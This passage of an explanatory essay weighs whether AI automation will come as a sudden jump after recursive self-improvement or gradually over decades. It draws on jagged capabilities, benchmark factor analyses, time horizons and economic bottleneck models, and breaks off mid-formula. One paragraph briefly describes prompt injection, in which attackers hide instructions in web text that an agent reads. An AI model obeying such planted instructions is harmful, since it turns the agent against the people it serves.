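# Jagged AI capabilities and the pace of automation: a sudden jump after recursive self-improvement, or a gradual process over years

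## The disagreement and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have *jagged capabilities*, meaning that their skill varies widely across tasks that people find about equally hard. The same system may find a software fault that a team of programmers could not, then mishandle a payment that any shop assistant would get right. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the word "jagged" to a study co-authored by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. Forecasters disagree about how long this unevenness will last once AI takes over AI research, and therefore about whether AI will automate human work suddenly or over a generation.

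One view is that AI research will be automated first and nearly all other work will follow within months. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of this kind, places three milestones within months of one another: an AI that outdoes the best programmers, an AI that outdoes the best AI researchers, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically every mental task. The other view is that AI will automate tasks one after another over years or decades, each at its own pace, and that AI research is just one of those tasks.

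### Tasks, jobs and self-improvement

A *task* is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a reconciled bank statement or a translated contract. A *job* is a bundle of tasks that one worker does. *Task automation* means that AI completes a task to an acceptable standard with no human doing or redoing any of it. A lawyer who lets AI draft a clause and then rewrites half of it may have saved an hour, but has not automated the task. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gives an example from his own podcast. A model could already tidy up his interview transcripts to some extent, but he kept paying a person to do it because the model did not learn his preferences over the months as an editor would.

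*Automated AI research* means that AI systems do the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides that work roughly between two roles. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor the runs, look for bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists decide what to try, allocate computing power and interpret odd results. The report uses "automated AI R&D" much more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up the work, so two people who agree that it has begun may mean very different things. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. Engineers still directed and reviewed that code, and people still chose most of the goals. Coding is only one kind of task, so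 this is well short of automated AI research as defined here.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. The term covers a wide range of systems. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a more modest form, in which a model proposes hundreds of small changes to a training recipe, a program tests them all, and the company keeps whatever worked. Researchers have automated this kind of search for years. A company that announces recursive self-improvement tells the public little until it explains which of these it has built.

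### Three curves

People arguing about the pace of automation often switch between three quantities. The first is laboratory capability, which is what a company's best system, released or not, can do in the company's own tests. The second is success on real tasks, which is the share of ordinary paid work that a system completes acceptably when the instructions are vague and much of the context is missing. The third is the work handed over, which is the share of paid work that employers now give to AI systems instead of people.

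These can look very different at about the same date. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small AI training program. Its models went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026, on a test where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Also in April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. On work handed over to AI, Narayanan reported in 2025 that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Stronger systems have come out since, so none of these numbers should be taken as today's level.

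A hypothetical example shows how test accuracy, success on whole tasks and automation can rise at different rates. Suppose that settling an insurance claim takes twenty steps, that any mistake spoils the claim, and that mistakes are independent. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will settle about 12% of claims (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it will settle 36%, and at 99% it will settle 82%. A nine-point rise in accuracy per step, which is roughly what a laboratory test measures, therefore raises success on whole claims by 70 points. Now suppose that insurers replace their claims systems only when a contract expires, and that a tenth of the contracts expire each year. The share of work handed to AI will then rise by ten points a year for a decade, however abruptly the AI became good enough.

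Slow technical progress can also lead to a sudden handover. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* retells an example from Andy Jones about horses. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, but for more than a hundred years this made little difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

Outsiders may also notice an acceleration late, because AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the companies.

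### The sudden-jump argument

The case for the first picture has four steps.

1. AI systems take over AI research before they take over most other work.
2. Their doing so greatly speeds up AI progress.
3. The systems that result soon do well in fields where earlier ones were weak.
4. Employers put those systems to work quickly.

The first step rests largely on what AI companies want. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every serious contender is trying to automate its own job, AI R&D, and treats other skills mainly as a way to raise money. The second step is a feedback loop. AI might at first make researchers 20% more productive. They would then build better systems that make them ten times as productive, then a hundred times and beyond, and along the way AI would learn to do the tasks it could not do at first.

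There are two routes to the third step. The usual one is *transfer*, in which skill gained in one field improves performance in another without separate training there. Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. Some people at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought this was obvious. Paleka's route needs much less transfer. In Paleka's route, companies neglect teaching and fiction while they focus on research. Once they have automated research, they would automate the neglected jobs in quick succession, so the change would be gradual for researchers but abrupt for teachers.

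For the fourth step, proponents often have in mind a *drop-in remote worker*, a hypothetical AI that can take over any computer-based job without the employer reorganising the work. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that companies hire people all the time and that taking on such an AI would be easier. It could read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and the employer could copy it without the usual risk of a bad hire.

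The conclusion requires all four steps. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, for example, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. Someone can therefore think every step is likely and still think a sudden jump by this route is unlikely.

### The gradual view

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have worked out the gradual view at length under the name "AI as normal technology". The name is misleading, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. They disagree with *AI 2027* about how it will arrive. In his talk, Narayanan divides the path into four stages: methods improve, companies turn the methods into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations rebuild themselves around the products. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started even in software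 engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

His model is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with belts and gears that carried power to every machine. Owners first tried replacing steam with electricity and changing nothing else, which did not work. The benefit came after some forty years, when they had learned to put power wherever they wanted it, lay out the building around an assembly line, and train and hire people differently.

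In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. A new medical treatment may need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials. Some regulations forbid useful applications outright, often for good reasons. Much of what a doctor or lawyer knows has never been recorded in a form a model could learn from. Narayanan also distinguishes between recursive self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic impact and superintelligence, which enthusiasts conflate, and denies that any of them implies another. On this account, a company could achieve recursive self-improvement next year with little effect on employment.

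Other doubts concern earlier steps in the chain. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* points out that research tasks will probably not all become automatable at once, which would spread the acceleration in step 2 over time. Some of the workshop participants rejected step 3 because they thought an AI trained to do AI research would need expensive new data and a lot of slow trial and error before it was useful in another field. Anthropic takes self-improvement very seriously and expects the skills to transfer, but it does not expect industry or markets to change at once as a result, because even a much more intelligent AI could not learn in a week what a drug does over decades of use.

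Much of the dispute over step 4 is about whether a capable AI is more like a power source, which a factory has to reorganise around, or a good new employee, who does most of the adapting. Patel thinks that talk of slow adoption is an excuse for models that still lack important abilities. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants find a place in an economy immediately, and a humanlike AI could do whatever they do to fit in. The slow uptake so far cannot settle the dispute because both sides predicted it, Narayanan because organisations are slow to change and Patel because the models fall short. Settling it would require an AI that could learn a job as a person does, and a count of how many firms then used it.

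### A jump without self-improvement

Patel's position suggests a third possibility. He attributes much of the limited usefulness of current models to one weakness they share, the lack of *continual learning*, by which he means the ability to get steadily better at a job by doing it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. Written instructions are of similarly limited help to a model, and this is a problem in a great many jobs.

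If one weakness keeps AI from automating thousands of jobs, fixing it could make them all automatable at once. Patel argued in June 2025 that continual learning would bring a huge discontinuity in the value of AI, even if models never wrote the software for their own successors. Copies of one model, deployed across the economy, would each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned, so in effect one AI would be learning every job at once. This argument replaces the first three steps of the sudden-jump argument with one fix, but the fourth step remains because employers must still adopt the systems.

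By December of that year he had become more doubtful that the change would be sudden. He expected some company to release a crude version, rivals to copy it soon after, and human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. His forecast is therefore considerably less abrupt than the mechanism he describes. The mechanism still matters because evidence against recursive self-improvement would not count against it.

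### From Good to the takeoff debate

The British mathematician Irving John Good made an early version of the sudden-jump argument in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine able to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody would need to work any more. His better-known 1965 paper gave the idea its usual form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be "the last invention that man need ever make".

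Because Good's definition includes the word "every", his machine has no weak fields, and step 3 follows from the definition. A system that is excellent at AI research but weak elsewhere does not meet that definition, so step 3 needs a separate argument in its case.

Later writers framed the question as the speed of *takeoff*, the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a slow change like the industrial revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Scott Alexander summarises the 2021 debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

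Christiano defined a slow takeoff in testable terms, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. Other writers use the labels differently. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, which would make the rush in *AI 2027* a moderate takeoff. Output is also an imperfect measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually while its part of the economy stayed too small to notice, until it suddenly dominated the total.

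Christiano's central argument was that people can usually build a somewhat worse version of an invention somewhat earlier, and that the worse version already has a large effect. By this argument, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons had no weaker precursor that destroyed a tenth of a city. He also cited human evolution, since human brains are only modestly larger than chimpanzee brains but only humans build nuclear reactors. He added that governments could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars worked. With delays like this, AI would have no visible effect on economic output until a far more powerful system arrived that didn't need anyone's permission.

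Yudkowsky had already started his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's paragraph, and in it he argued against extrapolating from past trends. Chip density had doubled about every eighteen months with human minds doing the research, and he argued that minds running a million times faster would hardly keep to the same schedule.

Christiano's answer about chimpanzees bears most directly on jagged capabilities. He said evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should pick up such gains as they go. Alexander compares the chimpanzee case to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and its sales jump as soon as it sets one up. If Christiano is right, progress should be smooth in the skills AI companies work on and may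 be abrupt in the skills they neglect, which Paleka thinks include nearly everything except AI research.

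## What uneven capability means and how large it is

If progress will be abrupt in the skills that AI companies neglect, it matters how far behind those skills are. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the study that the term "jagged" comes from, found such gaps in ordinary office work. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments and let some of them use GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available.

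Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to instruct it. About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the steps than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and earned grades about 32% higher from human markers.

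The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The correct answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. The AI users' recommendations also scored higher for coherence, so a manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

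The researchers had pretested the assignments until GPT-4 did well on one set and badly on the other. The experiment therefore shows that AI can do well on some tasks and badly on others of similar difficulty, but not how often this happens. It also measured the performance of people working with AI, whereas automation depends on what AI can do alone. GPT-4's particular weaknesses are also out of date.

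### Measured against people

Jaggedness is the spread of an AI's skill across tasks that people find equally hard. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time on every task at one level of difficulty is not jagged at that level. One that succeeds 95% of the time on half of those tasks and 25% on the other half has the same average but is very jagged.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a statistical model that captures this idea. They use data from METR, a research non-profit that times skilled professionals on software tasks and then sets AI systems the same tasks. From the record of which systems solved which tasks, they estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and write that difficulty as

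AI difficulty = *f*(log of human time) + remainder.

The function *f* gives the average AI difficulty of tasks that take people a given time. The remainder is how much harder or easier a task is for AI than the average task that takes people the same time, and the spread of the remainders is jaggedness in the sense above. Across METR's 228 tasks, human time predicts AI difficulty well. But *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are, on average, hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks.

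AI capabilities look uneven because we compare them with people's. Toner points out that the best vision models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, yet struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. This is strange only because people find the lines so much easier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar example. AI systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, but they scored little over 40% on simple computer chores that took people about two minutes. If we ranked tasks by how hard they are for AI instead, a clerk who could do the chores but needed days for the reading would seem to have uneven abilities.

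It also matters which people are timed. METR's contractors are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than staff who know it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used the five fastest solvers of each mathematical puzzle as its human standard, and warned that the results for individual models were sensitive to this choice.

### Jagged, unreliable and narrow

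A system is *unreliable* if it fails at random on a task it can sometimes do. An average success rate does not distinguish unreliability from jaggedness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* separates them for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

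If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task in the mixed third, the total variance of its results (0.25) would be the sum of the variance between tasks (0.167) and the average variance within a task (0.083). By this rough calculation, two-thirds of the variation would be jaggedness and one-third chance. Nguyen and Fithian find the same tendency across 26 systems. If only the system, the length of the task and chance determined success, about 60% of their sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

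Running GPT-5 ten times and keeping the best attempt would solve many tasks in the mixed third, provided someone could recognise the best attempt, but it would not help with the tasks that GPT-5 always fails. Unreliability is a problem even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. The best model scored 92.4%.

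*Narrowness* also differs from jaggedness, and means having no skill outside one field. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. A jagged system has some skill in nearly every field, so people are tempted to give it tasks it will get wrong.

### One ability or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor underlies performance on all of them. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions or tasks. If models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others, a single number per model will reproduce most of the table. The rest is a mixture of special strengths and noise.

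A single general capability score explains much of the variation in AI models' benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that such a score captured about half of the variation in late 2025. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the share at almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75% across 156 models. In human tests, a single score typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation. Results on AI benchmarks from different fields are almost as closely correlated as results on benchmarks from the same field. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between fields and 0.79 within them.

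Some of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, whether or not the skills are related. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, removed the effect of release date from the scores of 96 model configurations. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Zhu then hid each of four benchmarks based on paid or multi-step work and tried to predict it from the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The extra factors improved prediction slightly with the methods that fit best, but the single index did better with another family of methods.

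The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculates that its share peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after companies began releasing models specialised in step-by-step reasoning. But the later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

None of these numbers measures jaggedness, because they compare models with one another, not with people. If each new model gained ten points in both mathematics and computer use but always scored fifty points lower in computer use, a single factor would explain the whole table, even though every model in it would be extremely uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found something close to this. The systems it tested differed in overall ability but had similar relative strengths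 and weaknesses. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning was among the weakest.

A strong general factor suggests that weak skills rise along with strong ones, but it doesn't show why. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so a company that raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent one because of the largest pattern left in the scores after the general factor is removed. That pattern distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well at operating software on their own and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, about as one would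 expect if Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI admits that this is weak evidence, and experiments that train one skill and test others can address the question more directly. The answer matters a great deal to the sudden-jump argument, because in a contingent world even an automated research department would have to work on law, teaching and logistics separately.

### How far apart the fields are

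A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Measuring tasks in human time allows a rough comparison between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in software, contest mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

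A fiftyfold gap amounts to between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use would reach any given level about two years after software did. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month in both fields, the delay would shrink to less than six months, although the gap would still be fiftyfold. Capabilities could therefore stay uneven even as weak fields reached each level soon after strong ones. A field that doubles much more slowly, such as self-driving, would fall further behind every year unless its own pace changed.

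These estimates are rough. METR had to guess the human times for several benchmarks, and it abandoned time horizons for questions about videos because longer videos were hardly any more difficult. It also expects real work to be harder than benchmark tasks, which are usually cheap to run and score. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. MIT FutureTech's success rates by occupation cover more of the economy. A large gap may also come from a single fault that a company might fix quickly. On one computer-use benchmark, its creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

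In the strong fields, AI has since become too capable for time-horizon tests to measure fully. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the best software horizons had passed ten hours by 2026, and METR does not trust its own measurements above 16 hours. Horizons at 80% success are several times shorter. In cybersecurity, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

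### Why some tasks lag

Toner gives several reasons why the gaps may close slowly. The first is that some results are hard to check. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed, so they need a fast and dependable way to recognise success. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Her everyday example is planning children's summer holidays, which involves camps of different lengths, mixed reviews and friends who are going somewhere else. The task is not intellectually demanding, but it is hard to design a reward for it.

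Tests from late 2026 support her on this point. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR found that models were still improving exponentially at tasks a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

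Another cause is how much of a task's context a model can be given. A codebase is already text, so a programmer can give a model all of it. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward web portals and scattered guidance documents, some out of date. She also has to know who can grant an exception, and whether that person prefers email, a phone call or a chat message. An AI system built to do her job would probably have to be rebuilt for another university. Developers can partly make up for missing context with search tools and longer inputs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

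Toner also considers whether somebody is trying to make the AI fail. A scientist and her students can use a model without anyone trying to sabotage it. An agent that reads web pages may encounter *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text it reads, and a military system has an enemy with a strong motive to make it fail. A model that is good enough for the laboratory can therefore be useless on the battlefield. Better models may not solve this problem, since attackers can use them too.

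Physical presence also affects more work than it seems to. An event planner can do most of the job online but will do it better after walking around the venue. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. On her last visit, his apparatus had a takeaway container taped to it. An older colleague could advise him by video, which would usually count as remote work, but the advice comes from decades of handling equipment. Laboratories that mix powders and measure the result automatically suit machines much better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2026 AI Index figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

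Her last cause is relationships. Models can already build rapport with one person by text. Toner thinks it will be much longer before one can run a video call with several people who want different things as well as an experienced executive can, or build trust with a supplier over years. Social understanding is among the stronger abilities in the workplace profiles above, so the obstacle is probably less understanding people than giving them a reason to trust the model.

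Some of these causes look more permanent than others. Companies may find ways to reward work that is hard to check, and models may learn to gather their own context. But a more intelligent model would still face hostile users, and suppliers who want to deal with a person.

### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner disputes the assumption that this unevenness will disappear once AI can do AI research. Her clearest example of that assumption is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It shows a single line rising with the computing power behind each model. Labels up the side equate GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler, and the line continues straight up to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?".

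A single rising line is a fair picture of the general factor. The school-age labels are harder to defend because they imply that a model at a given level has all the abilities of a child that age. No smart high schooler would have raised the grades of elite consultants by a third, as GPT-4 did in the shoe assignment. Likewise, a model whose average reaches the level marked "researcher" may still lack some of the skills that research requires.

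Toner agrees that AI may eventually surpass people at practically everything, and that it may be very disruptive soon. Her argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She compares the process to a box of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. The temperature will predictably even out, but anything inside the box goes through turbulence first.

The best evidence that the unevenness is fading comes from Mollick (2026), who helped to name it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and answered "almost". He still saw important areas where it fell well behind people, but said these weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.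 Toner's examples of AI failure were mostly simple errors, such as a shop-running model that gave customers a made-up payment address. Those examples now look more dated than her explanations. She would predict the useless evaluations that METR received, for instance, because that work is hard to check.

The two sides may also mean different things by unevenness going away. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that the gap between AI's best and worst performance has been growing, because its strongest skills keep improving while its weakest remain well below human level. If this trend continues, the other skills will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest one reaches it. AI could then do all the work in question and be more jagged than ever. The sudden-jump argument therefore requires only that the last weak skills become good enough soon after AI research is automated, even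 if the gap keeps growing. In 2025, METR had too few measurements from fields with short time horizons to say whether those fields would catch up or stagnate.

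## How one weak task holds up a job

Most jobs need several skills, so an AI's weakest skill can matter more to an employer than its average. A *bottleneck task* is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits the output of a whole job or process. How much it limits output depends on how the tasks combine, which economists have modelled in several ways.

### Errors multiply

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. It describes processes in which every task must go well for the result to be worth anything. The theory multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so one bad task spoils the work put into all the others.

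Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 60% of the time. If failures are independent, it will complete the whole job 55% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.60). Cutting the failure rate on each of the nine strong tasks from 1% to 0.1% would raise that only to 59%. Raising the success rate on the weak task to 95% instead would bring it to 87%. Large gains in a model's best skills can therefore do very little for an employer who wants to hand over the whole job.

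Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Call that quality *q* when the worker splits the time evenly, so that output is *q*ⁿ. If the firm gives *k* of the tasks to machines of quality *θ*, output becomes

θᵏ × (q × n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

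The fraction *n*/(*n* − *k*) appears because the worker now has more time for each remaining task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the "focus effect". If a firm automates five tasks out of ten, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, and output rises as long as the machines are more than half as good as the worker was. Machines exactly as good as the worker would multiply output by 32. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A 32-fold increase is absurd for most real jobs because it requires that twice the time always bring twice the quality, and a radiologist who looks at a scan for twice as long does not become twice as accurate.

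The model also explains why firms might automate several tasks together. If a job has three tasks, we can count the worker's unaided output as 1. Each machine costs 2.5 and does its task 1.5 times as well as the worker did. One machine raises output to about 3.4, but subtracting its cost leaves about 0.9, less than the worker produces alone. Two machines raise output to 6.75, which leaves 1.75 after their cost. If the machines improved while their cost stayed the same, the firm would buy none until their quality reached 1.41 times the worker's, and would then buy two at once.

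### The slow part sets the pace

A bottleneck can also be a matter of time. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, the other 10% still takes as long as before, so the whole job can go at most ten times faster. If AI makes that 90% only ten times faster, the whole job goes about five times faster. The same limit applies to AI research, where experiments have to wait for computing power.

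The share *p* must be a share of time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal reviews, points out that a manager can't infer from a high success rate on routine cases whether the cases left to people take longer than average. If AI settles 90% of the cases but the rest used to take half of the staff's hours, the organisation can at most double its speed.

AI can save a great deal of labour on a job even when one weak task prevents full automation. Mollick gives an example from medicine in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical studies. The work took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email the original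 researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. If such chores had taken 1% of the original twelve work-years, they would need about six weeks of human work, far more than the AI's two days, but the reviews would still get done nearly a hundred times faster.

### Weak links in a whole economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to national output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they combine the amounts *Y*ᵢ of all the tasks in an economy into total output *Y* by the formula

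Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number *σ*, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is a *weak link*: however much the economy produces of the others, a shortage of this one limits the total. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of national income. With everything else unchanged, output is multiplied by

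(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less if *σ* is lower. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of national income, and is infinitely productive at it. Output rises by less than a fifth at their preferred *σ* of 0.3, more than triples at 0.75, and has no limit at 1.

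Their most intuitive evidence for a low value comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers peaked at 4.3% around 2000 and has since dropped to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it. Studies of how readily machines replace workers also tend to find values below 1. But the computers firms used over this period could not do most of what an office worker does, and an AI that could might be a much closer substitute for workers.

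Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but hadn't used them for any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. By this estimate, growth came mostly from using machines for new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones. The estimate relies on a shaky measurement, because the researchers asked ChatGPT what share of tasks businesses had automated in each decade. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

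The small gains from infinite productivity also depend on workers staying on their current tasks. Suppose all tasks are alike, people do all of them at first, and machines then become infinitely productive at 95% of them. With *σ* at 0.3, output grows 3.6-fold if nobody switches tasks. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining 5% and do those tasks as well as the people already there, output grows about 72-fold, which is the focus effect applied to a whole economy instead of one worker.

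Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move, but growth still picks up slowly. If AI automation follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may bring the risks sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link to do great damage.

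Someone can accept the formula and still dispute these dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out a separate loop in which AI improves AI, and digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them. Still, the objections are fair. The formula shows how much a bottleneck limits output while it lasts, but Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how long it will last comes largely from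 decades in which people did nearly all the research.

### Chains of tasks

In the models so far, a task that AI does badly stays with a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this need not be so. They consider *chains*, runs of consecutive tasks that AI performs without anyone checking the work in between. The worker checks only the final result and has the AI start again if it is wrong. If one check takes time *t* and the AI succeeds at the tasks with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, the expected human time is

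t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ).

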